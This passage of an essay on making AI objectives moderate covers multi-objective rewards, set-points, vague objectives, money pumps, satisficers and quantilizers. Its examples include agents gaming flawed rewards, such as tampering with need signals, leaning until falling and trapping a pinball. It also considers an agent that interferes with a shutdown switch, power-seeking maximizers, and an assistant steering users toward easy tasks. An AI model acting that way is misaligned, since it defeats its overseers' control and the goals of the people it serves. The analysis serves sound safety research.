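Much of the case for separate rewards is that they let the people in charge decide the trade-offs. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers might design a controller for a reservoir. They choose a reward for generating power and penalties for floods and for failing to irrigate farms, see what the agent does, and adjust the numbers until its behavior looks acceptable. The engineers thus settle a trade-off that should be up to the government, and they never see the options they didn't try. With separate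 rewards, the agent can work out a range of policies for the responsible people to choose from. Vamplew and colleagues want people to keep reviewing and adjusting that choice after the agent is in use.

Separate scores also make mistakes easier to understand. In another example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot knocks over a vase. If the robot used one overall score, it could report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely. The owner might then decide that the robot had given too much weight to avoiding the dog.

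Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert made a broader case for multi-objective agents in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. One reader asked whether an agent that computes a list of scores V and combines them with a function S is any different from an agent with the single objective S(V).

Decision theory largely supports this objection. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximizing the expected value of one utility function:

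- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if it is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

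Every rule in the first table except strict priority satisfies all four axioms if the agent scores each outcome and averages the scores. Strict priority violates continuity. Suppose x comes first and the options are A = (50, 10, 40), B = (50, 5, 45) and C = (40, 60, 0). A is better than B, and B is better than C, so continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But a gamble with any chance of C gives less than 50 units of x on average, which makes it worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is simply A, which is better than B. An agent that cannot compare some options at all violates completeness, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no reward function can encode such a goal.

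So for most rules, an agent with several objectives does nothing that an agent with a suitable single objective could not do. Marklund and colleagues likewise apply their warning about fixed objectives to those that combine several elements. The set-point agent is moderate because of the shape of its utility function, and a single goal with a set-point would have the same effect.

But a single utility function may not translate into a simple reward for each step. Suppose an agent collects one unit at each of four steps and its utility is the square root of the total, so its final utility is 2. Rewarding each step with the square root of that step's unit would give a total of 4. The correct reward for the fourth unit is √4 − √3, or about 0.27, and calculating it requires knowing that the agent had already collected three. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward based only on the latest step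 requires a fifth condition, about how preferences carry over from one step to the next.

The reader also granted that separate scores have the advantage of letting people inspect V and change S while the agent is running. This helps people supervise the agent, but it doesn't moderate the agent unless someone looks at V or changes S.

Heitzig makes a different distinction, between agents that choose an action by searching for a maximum and agents that can merely be described as maximizers. Any program can be described as maximizing a function that equals 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for everything else. Heitzig's worry is about agents that search. The distinction may help to defend agents that choose in some other way, but not the set-point agent in the table, which does search.

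### What set-points cost

An AI's designers have to choose its targets. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a study of agents with simulated bodily needs, treats set-points as fundamental to whether an agent can survive and function. The number of units an AI should take has no such basis, so designers can easily get it wrong.

In the stock example, others get 60 units only because the targets add up to 40. With targets of 60 and 60, the agent chooses (50, 50, 0). If a designer types 200 instead of 20 as the target for x, the agent chooses (100, 0, 0), as the original x-maximizer did, because the shortfall in x is so large that each unit does more good there than in y. With the target for y at 20, any target for x of 120 or more has this result.

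Pihlakas recognizes that an agent can end up giving all of its attention to an unreachable target, because that target is always the furthest from being met. He thinks agents will sometimes have to abandon such targets. He also notes that a need can be limited at any one time but unlimited over the long run. For example, people who have had enough novelty today will want more tomorrow. An agent that needs 40 fresh units every day will eventually use up any stock that does not renew itself.

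Even with sensible targets, an agent may go to great lengths to stay on them. If x fluctuates, the expected squared distance from the target is

(average of x − 20)² + variance of x.

An agent whose average is exactly 20 can still improve its score by reducing the variance. Suppose the variance is 4, and using g units of z on guards and repairs cuts it to 4/(1 + g). The first unit halves the variance and the sixtieth hardly changes it, but the agent loses nothing it values by using every unit, so it leaves none for anyone else. A penalty of 0.01 points per unit would make it stop at 19 units, and a penalty of 1 point per unit would make it stop at 1.

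Safety goals can have the same effect. Pihlakas imagines an AI with a safety constraint so strict that it uses all the universe's resources to verify that it is safe. He would give safety checks diminishing returns too, so that at some point the agent gains more from doing something else. That works only if the agent has other goals that compete for the same resources, or if its designers included a penalty for using them.

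An agent might also tamper with the measurement instead of meeting the need. A limited reward would seem to discourage this. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this on agents with three needs, which they relieved by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. At each step, the reward was the fall in the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so the sum started at 0.75. Because the rewards add up to the starting sum minus the final one, no agent could earn more than 0.75 from them in an episode. Agents earned a separate reward for solving the task, which involved finding a key and unlocking a door.

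Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. In one task, agents with this action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In another, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without it. On every layout that Metoyer checked, solving the task earned more total reward than any alternative, so the failure came from how the agents learned, not from the reward. The agents did nothing drastic, and their actions stayed close to random. In the first task, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run.

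## Pursuing a vague objective

The agents in the last section all worked with exact numbers, such as a weight of 0.6 on x or a target of 20 units. Designers often don't have such numbers. They may be sure that x and y both matter, and that neither matters three times as much as the other, but be unable to say anything more precise. They could then give the agent an objective that is vague in the same way.

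### Vagueness, ignorance and uncertainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinetist. She may find the choice hard because she doesn't know what the two lives would be like, a difficulty that learning more facts would remove.

Some choices stay hard even when all the facts are known. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who needed him.

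Alternatively, the would-be lawyer may believe that there is one correct way to weigh money against music, and not know what it is. She is then uncertain about a precise objective, and she can treat her uncertainty as she would treat uncertainty about the weather. Suppose an agent's objective is wx + (1 − w)y, and it thinks w is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected score of a division is

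E[w]x + (1 − E[w])y,

where E[w] is the average value of w. Only the average matters, so the agent behaves as if it were certain of that one weight. Here the average is 0.5, and every division with x + y = 100 ties at 50 points. If the agent leaned slightly toward higher weights, so that the average was 0.51, it would take (100, 0, 0). Either way it is a maximizer again.

This averaging assumes that the candidate objectives share a scale. Multiplying one objective's scores by ten would not change its ranking of the divisions, but would give it ten times the influence on the average.

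Uncertainty does change behavior if the agent can learn more before it acts. An agent that knew w would take whichever corner was better and score 60 on average instead of 50, so an uncertain agent has a reason to ask someone first. If the objective is vague, no correct value of w exists, so the agent has nothing to ask about unless people are willing to make the objective more precise.

A hard choice also differs from a tie. If the two careers were exactly equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But many people would still have no preference after the raise. This is the *small improvement argument*, and it suggests that one option can be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good. Preferences with such gaps are *incomplete* and violate the first of the four axioms behind expected utility.

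### What makes a comparison hard

Philosophers disagree about what these gaps are. Raz thought that the options are *incomparable*, so it is false that law is better, false that music is better, and false that they are equal. He traced some cases of incomparability to social practices. People are indignant when someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being capable of companionship. He did not mean that companionship is worth more. Someone who takes the money has chosen a different kind of life and need not be acting against reason.

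In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), a chapter in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, John Broome instead thinks that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is. A vague word has many possible precise meanings, which he calls sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. If law is better than music on some sharpenings and worse on others, it is indeterminate which is better.

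Broome once supported this view with a principle about comparisons. Roughly, if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y might count as better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He has since accepted a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to spend his holidays in large countries. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France might count as better than Ireland, but it isn't definitely better.

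Broome now relies more on the fact that hard comparisons seem to come in degrees. As the journey to Britain gets safer, the case for Sartre's student to leave gets steadily stronger. Vagueness explains this easily, because leaving becomes better than staying on more and more sharpenings. If the two options are incomparable, there is a range in which a safer journey doesn't change how leaving compares with staying.

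In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that "on a par" is a fourth way two things can compare, besides better, worse and equal. In her main argument, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks one small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. In *Heaps and Chains* (2014), Elson asks whether this is a version of the paradox in which removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy a heap.

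Chang's objection to the vagueness view is stronger. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, from the same collection as Broome's chapter, she points out that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by decree, since only the use of the word is at stake. But if someone decrees that banking is a better career than interior design, the question of which is better remains open.

Epistemicism, a minority view, holds that one career is better but nobody can know which. If so, hard comparisons are a kind of uncertainty, and an agent could average over the possible rankings.

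A designer can write a vague objective without settling this dispute. Such an objective allows several precise ways of weighing the goods, and the usual model is the set of these *admissible weightings*. One option is better than another if it scores higher on every admissible weighting. If the weightings disagree, there is a gap. Broome would call each weighting a sharpening, while Raz could read the disagreement as incomparability and Chang could read it as parity.

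Suppose w can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Giving up 1 unit of x for 3 units of y is then an improvement under every weighting, but giving up 1 for 2 is an improvement only under some. The model therefore allows both easy and hard choices. Wang argues that the standard methods for multiple objectives cannot distinguish the two. A weighted sum always produces an answer, so no choice ever looks hard. Computing the frontier can make even an easy choice look hard, because preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on it.

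### Three ways to choose

An agent with a set of weightings still needs a rule for choosing. Here are three:

- The *best-somewhere rule* permits any option that is best on at least one admissible weighting.
- The *unbeaten rule* permits any option unless a single rival beats it on every admissible weighting.
- The *cautious rule* picks the option whose score on its least favorable weighting is highest.

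When w ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the best-somewhere rule permits (0, 100, 0), which is best whenever w is below 0.5, and (100, 0, 0), which is best whenever w is above 0.5. It also permits every other split of the 100 units between x and y, because all splits tie for best when w is exactly 0.5. The unbeaten rule permits the same splits, since moving a unit between x and y in either direction is a loss on some weighting.

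The two rules differ when the frontier bends inward, as in the earlier example where the only options for x and y were (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The option (4, 4) is not best on any weighting, but neither of the others beats it on every weighting, because each scores only 3 on its least favorable weighting. The unbeaten rule therefore permits (4, 4), but the best-somewhere rule doesn't.

The cautious rule applies maximin to weightings instead of outcomes. In the stock example, the least favorable weighting puts 0.7 on the smaller share. On that weighting (100, 0, 0) scores 30, (60, 40, 0) scores 46 and (50, 50, 0) scores 50, so the agent picks the equal split. Because the agent now ranks every option by a single number, it is a maximizer with no gaps in its preferences. It also may not be very cautious. If the agent calculates a gamble's expected score on each weighting, a coin toss between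 (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 0) scores 50 on all of them, which ties it with the equal split.

All three rules leave z at 0, because every admissible weighting gives it no weight. Vagueness about how x compares with y affects only which point the agent chooses on the frontier between x and y. Diminishing returns don't change this. If the objective is w√x + (1 − w)√y, the best-somewhere and unbeaten rules permit every point from about (16, 84, 0) to (84, 16, 0), which excludes the corners but still leaves nothing for anyone else.

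The result can change if the objective is also vague about whether z matters. Suppose the weight on z can be anything from 0 to some maximum, and x and y share the remaining weight in the same proportions as before.

| Rule | z has no weight | Weight on z up to 0.2 | Weight on z up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-somewhere | any split between x and y | any split between x and y | any division at all |
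| Unbeaten | any split between x and y | any split between x and y | any division at all |
| Cautious | (50, 50, 0) | (50, 50, 0) | (33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓) |

If z has weight c, then taking one unit from z and giving half each to x and y changes the score by (1 − c)/2 − c, which is positive exactly when c is below one third. If c is below one third on every admissible weighting, the agent always does better by taking everything from z.

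When some weightings give z more than a third, the best-somewhere and unbeaten rules permit the agent to leave everything for others, but they still permit (100, 0, 0). Neither rule selects among the permitted divisions, so how much others get depends on how the agent habitually breaks ties. Only the cautious rule requires moderation. Leaving too much does badly under a weighting that ignores z, leaving too little does badly under a weighting of 0.4 on z, and the equal split is the best the agent can do against both.

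### Where the admissible weightings end

A vague objective was supposed to spare designers from choosing an exact weight, but they now seem to need two, because a computer program needs an actual number for each end of the range. If 0.3 is admissible, it is hard to see why 0.29 should not be. Words like "bald" have no sharp line between clear cases and borderline ones, and "admissible" probably has none either. Elson draws the zone of hard comparisons with dashed edges for this reason, leaving open what kind of boundary it has.

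In the stock example this number rarely matters. With no weight on z, widening the range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.2–0.8 doesn't change what any of the three rules permits. The result depends on whether the range includes 0.5. If w runs from 0.49 to 0.7, the cautious rule picks (50, 50, 0) and the other two permit every split. If it runs from 0.51 to 0.7, all three choose (100, 0, 0). The upper limit on the weight of z has a similar threshold. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.34 takes the cautious agent from leaving nothing for others to leaving a third of the stock.

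An exact weight has the same tipping point at 0.5. The ends of a wide range are at least away from the tipping point for x and y. But designers who cannot say whether the largest reasonable weight on z is 0.33 or 0.34 still need to be precise.

An agent with a vague objective could treat admissibility as a matter of degree. Broome thinks an option is more permissible the more sharpenings it does well on, and some rules for robust decisions count weightings in a similar way. But if the agent uses the degrees to compute an average weight, it has a precise objective again.

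### The money pump

Some decision theorists think that a rational agent would have no gaps in its preferences, because other people could exploit an agent that did. Their argument uses a *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent is willing to make one at a time but that leaves it worse off overall. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence.

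The pump against incomplete preferences works like this when w can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7:

1. The agent holds A = (60, 40, 0), and a trader offers B = (40, 60, 0) in exchange. B scores higher if w is 0.3 and A scores higher if w is 0.7. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers A⁻ = (59, 40, 1) in exchange for B. The weightings disagree again, so the agent may accept again.
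3. The agent now holds A⁻, which is A with one unit of x missing. It is worse off on every weighting.

The trader can repeat the process from A⁻, and another unit is lost each time. In the stock example, the lost units go to z, so everyone else would welcome the losses. An agent that learned to avoid these losses would leave everyone else with less.

Nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to make these trades. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) distinguishes pumps that force an agent to lose from pumps that only allow it to, and this is the second kind. The argument has force if a capable agent should rule out a sure loss altogether, rather than avoid it by luck.

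On Broome's account, the problem with the trades is that at least one of them is a mistake on every weighting, although it may be indeterminate which. The first is a mistake if w is above 0.5, and the second is a mistake if w is below about 0.51. But Broome doesn't think people must stick to their earlier choices. Sartre's student might stay at home, regret it, and leave the next day by a more dangerous route. One of his two choices was wrong, and the mistake may lie mostly in the first.

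Chang proposes a different safeguard. She thinks people can create a new reason to stay with an option by committing to it. A clarinetist who has committed herself to music, for example, has a reason to refuse a second-rate legal career. Broome points out that this doesn't help people who drift into a choice without committing to anything.

### Agents that remember

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley rejects the claim that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid such losses. He suggests a simple policy under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent can still trade A for B, but it then refuses A⁻.

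Petersen develops this into a formal rule for agents that plan ahead, building on one that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's agent discards every option that is worse than some other, then discards anything it considers exactly as good as a discarded option. Petersen's agent applies this to whole plans, and breaks ties against plans that were worse than an alternative at an earlier stage. In the pump, where it could end up with A, B or A⁻, it discards any plan that ends in A⁻ and may follow any of the others. Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have followed, and extends the result to cases where the agent is unsure what will happen.

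Whether this answers Gustafsson depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational now depends only on what can still happen. Thornley's policy violates it, because an agent that once held A must refuse A⁻, while an agent that started with B and faces exactly the same future may accept it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats the policy's success as a reason to doubt the principle. For someone designing a machine, it matters more in practice that a program can keep a record of what it has turned down.

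In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness works, at least for predicting how AI systems will behave. But he doubts that advanced AI would become completely immune to money pumps, because immunity has fewer benefits and greater drawbacks than people tend to assume.

A weakness in an agent's preferences does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. That person could also use lies, threats or a better understanding of the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Developers could instead put the effort of making preferences consistent into improving the system in other ways. Maximizing expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when an agent represents the world in fine detail. Bales observes that many company boards face intense competition and still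 decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Bales concludes that competition and training will probably push AI systems toward consistency, most strongly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. So an agent with a vague objective might lose some of its gaps during development, especially those that others could exploit. He adds that knowing an agent is consistent does little to predict what it will do, since that depends on its utility function.

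### Whether the agent settles on one weighting

An agent that remembers what it has turned down accepts fewer options over time. After trading A for B, for example, it refuses A⁻, which it would once have accepted. If its choices settle enough comparisons in this way, the agent might end up acting on one precise weighting, and its objective would have been vague only temporarily. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

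In the stock example, the agent can make choices that no single value of w explains. Suppose it chooses between (60, 40, 0) and (40, 59, 1) and takes the second, which is better only if w is below 0.49. The next day, with a fresh stock, it chooses between (61, 39, 0) and (80, 19, 1) and again takes the second, which is better only if w is above 0.51. Thornley's policy allows both choices because neither division is worse on every weighting than an option the agent has turned down.

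Petersen proves more generally that an agent's choices stay open among options that are mutually incomparable and that no other option beats. That covers every split of the 100 units between x and y. A further theorem guarantees a minimum number of open choices even when unforeseen options keep appearing, but it assumes that if P is comparable with Q, and Q with R, then P is comparable with R. That assumption fails in the stock example, where (60, 40, 0) and (40, 60, 0) are both better than (0, 0, 100) but aren't comparable with each other.

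The alignment researcher John Wentworth, commenting on Petersen's article, doubted that any of this addresses the practical worry. As he understood the rule, the agent picks one permitted plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. If the agent takes (100, 0, 0), it matters little to everyone else that it could have chosen differently.

Wentworth was thinking of Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down. Thornley wants such a system to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that it won't spend resources on controlling the off switch. Wentworth feared that the system would arbitrarily choose a plan in which nobody presses the switch, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen replied that other parts of the proposal are meant to prevent this, but had not yet worked out how the two rules interact.

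Another commenter described an agent that holds A⁻ and can trade it for B, and then trade B for A. If the agent refuses to trade when it has no preference, it misses a sure gain. Petersen's rule avoids this loss by letting the agent finish with either A or B, but not with A⁻. The agent must therefore give up A⁻ for B, even though it doesn't prefer B. If the switch stays off in A⁻ and someone presses it in B, the agent has a reason to interfere with the switch. Gaps in preferences remove the agent's direct reason to care which of two things happens, but one of them may still lead to something it wants.

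### Agents without one utility function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should deliberately build some AI systems with incomplete preferences, partly because people's own preferences have gaps. A system that fills those gaps for its users might, for example, steer them toward the career it ranks highest before they have formed their own preference. Another reason is safety, because many kinds of utility function would give a maximizer reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown.

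Their model is a tool, which does one job at a time and has no stake in which job comes next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show why a general assistant would not work like this if its reward R(s, c) depended on both the state of the world s and the current task c. If the assistant added up its rewards over time and got more from easy tasks, it would have a reason to talk its user into assigning those.

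They propose that the assistant should have complete preferences only among futures with the same tasks at the same times. It could then compare two ways of filling in a tax return, but it could not compare a future in which its user asks for a tax return with one in which the user asks for a poem. It would have no reliable tendency to prefer one set of tasks to another, although the commenter's example suggests that this would depend on the details of its choice rule.

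This remedy affects which job the agent does, but the agent still maximizes within each job. Suppose people ask it for x on Monday and y on Tuesday, with a new stock each day. The agent has no reason to influence their choice, but it takes (100, 0, 0) on Monday and (0, 100, 0) on Tuesday, leaving nothing for anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale. They add that doing so may never be necessary if developers keep powerful systems limited in scope.

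## Stopping at good enough: satisficers, quantilizers and aspiration-based agents

Designers who cannot say how x weighs against y can ask for at least 20 units of each instead of leaving the weights vague. Whether an agent stops there depends on how it uses the threshold, even though it seems to have no reason to take more once it has enough of both. People use "satisficing" for several different rules.

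### Four rules called satisficing

Simon treated satisficing as a way of searching. The agent looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets the threshold, so the result depends on where it starts. An agent that starts with nothing and adds units to x and y in turn stops at (20, 20, 60), while one that starts at (100, 0, 0) and moves units from x to y stops at (80, 20, 0).

Some researchers have turned Simon's idea into a rule for learning by trial and error. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyze an agent that values each option at

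(share of past trials) × (average reward − threshold).

Suppose the agent has tried option A eight times, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B twice, with an average of 0.5. If the threshold is 0.4, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.02, so the agent sticks with A. If the threshold is 0.8, A scores −0.16 and B scores −0.06, so the agent tries B, the less familiar option. If no option can meet the threshold, the agent never settles on one. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues found that the agent did better if it adjusted the threshold based on its results.

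In this kind of work, the threshold mainly controls how long the agent explores. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) describes an agent that derives a threshold for each situation from one overall target. Once an action's estimated value exceeds the threshold, the agent stops exploring and keeps choosing the action with the highest estimated value. If only the best option meets the threshold, satisficing and optimizing select the same option.

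The philosopher Michael Slote used "satisficing" for a claim about what is right or rational. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that Simon's seller accepts an offer because he cannot know what later offers will be, whereas Slote's agent knows all her options. Slote thought someone could rationally sell a house for a large sum even if she would prefer a higher price and could get it with no extra effort.

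Other rules build the threshold into a score. An agent with a *capped utility* might maximize min(x, 20) + min(y, 20), which stops rising once the agent has 20 units of each. Another agent might maximize the probability of getting at least 20 units of each. Both agents are still maximizers, since the threshold only changes what they maximize.

### Making sure

If nothing can go wrong, neither of those maximizers gains anything by taking more than 20 units of each. But suppose each unit has a one-in-ten chance of being unusable, and the agent finds out which ones only after taking them.

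| Units taken of x and of y | Chance of at least 20 usable units of each | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 20 each | 1.5% | 60 |
| 26 each | 97.6% | 48 |
| 30 each | 99.98% | 40 |
| 50 each | almost exactly 100% | 0 |

Every extra unit makes success slightly more likely, so the agent that maximizes the probability of success chooses (50, 50, 0). The capped-utility agent does the same, because each extra unit also slightly raises its expected score. The last 40 units raise the chance of success by less than 0.02 percentage points, but neither agent has any other use for them.

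This explains why Simon's house seller stops and the cauldron agent in the first section doesn't. The seller only checks whether the offer in his hand meets his $15,000 threshold. The cauldron agent tries to make a probability as high as possible, and a probability can nearly always go a little higher. To stop the agent, designers can put a threshold on the probability. If a 95% chance of success is good enough, (26, 26, 48) passes.

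The two maximizers behave differently when success is unlikely. An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching 20 units would recklessly choose a 10% chance of 20 over a guaranteed 19, while the agent with the capped utility would take the 19. Some animals behave a little like the reckless agent. Shinriki and colleagues cite studies in which foragers tend to prefer variable sources of food when they expect to fall short of their needs, and reliable ones when they expect to have enough.

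People near a threshold may also go to extremes to pass it. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* imagines schools that pay teachers a bonus if their students' test scores pass a cutoff. Good teachers are confident that their students will pass, so they can teach well instead of drilling for the test, while bad teachers still drill. The good teachers behave better only because the commenter assumes they already care somewhat about real learning, which the cutoff leaves them free to act on.

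### What a threshold leaves open

A threshold determines which options pass, but the agent still has to choose among them. When the agent needs at least 20 units each of x and y, (20, 20, 60) and (80, 20, 0) both pass, although people value the first at 16.7 and the second at 13.4. In whole units, 1,891 divisions pass, and they leave everyone else anywhere from 0 to 60 units. The threshold on probability has the same problem, because (26, 26, 48) and (50, 50, 0) both pass the 95% test.

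This is the main objection to satisficing as a way of making agents moderate. Once the agent has met both thresholds, 60 units remain, and the rule doesn't determine who gets them. These leftover resources are called *slack*. If the agent leaves the slack alone, it must be because of some other feature of its design, such as the order in which it searches or a penalty for each unit it takes. If the cause is a penalty, the agent is maximizing again, and its moderation depends on the size of the penalty.

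Another objection is that satisficing permits needlessly bad choices. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some respect. Slote's house seller may choose a dominated option by turning down a higher price when accepting it has no downside, which looks irrational. Simon can reply that finding a better offer usually takes time and thought, but this doesn't help Slote, whose seller already knows about the higher offer. Slote holds that she may still turn it down because the lower price is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a compromise in which meeting the threshold is necessary for a rational choice but not sufficient. The agent could then use other grounds to choose among the options that meet it, such as discarding any that are dominated.

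For an agent that shares resources with others, the compromise can undo the benefit of satisficing. If only x and y count, (50, 50, 0) dominates (20, 20, 60), because it has more of both. An agent that discards dominated options must then use up the entire stock, and z is 0 again. The designers can avoid this if they remember to count z too. Then no division of the full stock dominates any other, so the agent discards none of them. The compromise is then harmless and occasionally useful, since it would stop an agent from taking 20 units each of x and y and burning the other 60.

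A satisficer needs a further rule for choosing among acceptable options. Info-gap theory ranks them by robustness. Other researchers have proposed choosing at random from the better actions a trusted person might take, or aiming for a target with both a lower and an upper limit.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the random rule. A *quantilizer* starts with a *base distribution*, a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by its own objective, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one action at random from that fraction. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring action that the base allows.

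In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an AI system must reduce cancer rates. It could succeed by giving people some other fatal disease first. A maximizer with a badly written objective might do that, but a person almost never would, so a quantilizer based on human behavior is unlikely to.

Taylor proved a limit on how much worse than its base a quantilizer can be. Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. If h(a) ≥ 0 is the harm from action a, then

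expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base.

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what it is under the base distribution. The quantilizer works without a specification of h, so the limit applies even to harms that nobody thought of.

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a reward equal to x, the number of units it takes, and the rest go to others. If the base distribution is uniform from 0 to 100 units, the quantilizer takes between 90 and 100, or 95 on average. If the base distribution is uniform from 0 to 40 units, it takes between 36 and 40, or 38 on average. The objective and q are the same in both cases, so the quantilizer's moderation comes from the base distribution.

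The guarantee can also provide no protection. In the first section, others needed at least 10 units to survive. The base that ranges up to 100 units leaves them with less than 10 units 10% of the time. The quantilizer's chance of doing so is therefore at most 10 × 10%, or 100%, and it does leave them with too little every time.

### Choosing q

A smaller q usually gives a higher score, but the danger can be hard to see until it is too late. Suppose the base takes all 100 units one time in a thousand, and between 0 and 40 units otherwise.

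| q | Average units taken | Chance of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 20.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 38.6 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 45.8 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 100% |

Going from imitation to q = 0.1 nearly doubles what the agent takes. Lowering q further to 0.01 adds only about 7 units, and about three quarters of that gain comes from runs where it takes everything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes quantilization because designers can turn q down and watch performance improve until the system fails, possibly without warning. The article also asks where a trusted base would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm.

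Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what designers need to know. He splits an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and a hidden part, which they left out. He assumes that the hidden part costs at most k on average when people demonstrate the task. If the hidden part can only do harm, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

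(its average explicit reward) − k/q.

For the base that takes 0 to 40 units, the average explicit reward is 40 − 20q. If k is 0.2, the best choice of q is 0.1, which guarantees 36. If k is 5, the best choice is 0.5, which guarantees 20. If k is 20 or more, the agent should imitate the base. If designers choose q = 0.1 because they think k is 0.2, but it is really 5, they are guaranteed only −12, whereas imitation would have guaranteed 15.

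When the hidden part can only do harm, no strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilizing for the same explicit reward. This advantage disappears if actions can also have large hidden benefits. Suppose the base chooses each of two actions half the time. The action with the lower explicit reward has a hidden benefit of 1,000, and the other has a hidden harm of 1,000. The benefit and harm cancel out on average for the base, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks the harmful action. Carey shows that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. When the harm is limited but the benefits are not, either imitating or maximizing gives the best guarantee.

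Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward without falling, but the reward was for leaning forward, so an agent that maximized it leaned until it fell over. Another was a pinball game in which a player can run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by copying the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

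The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. They may have done worse partly because they had only a limited set of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly.

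*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an older experiment with a simpler kind of error. Agents moved on a grid with up to four good squares worth 0.9 and one faulty square that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Standard learning agents could not overcome the false reward. Quantilizing helped, because random choice protects an agent when most of the options that look good are good. An agent that picks at random among squares displaying at least 0.8 lands on a good one four times out of five when there are four good squares, but only half the time when there is one.

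### How much a quantilizer can achieve

Staying close to a safe base may make an agent safe but useless. Marklund and colleagues describe a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. It could hardly cause a catastrophe, but even the best tenth of its movements wouldn't accomplish much. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is a general problem, because a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since an agent that draws options from the base until it finds one in the top thousandth will need about a thousand draws.

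The argument about power shows that quantilizing has a drawback, but the drawback may be acceptable. In the last table, the agent with q = 0.1 takes nearly twice as much as the base and has a 1% chance of taking everything. Whether that risk is worth accepting depends on how bad it is to take everything.

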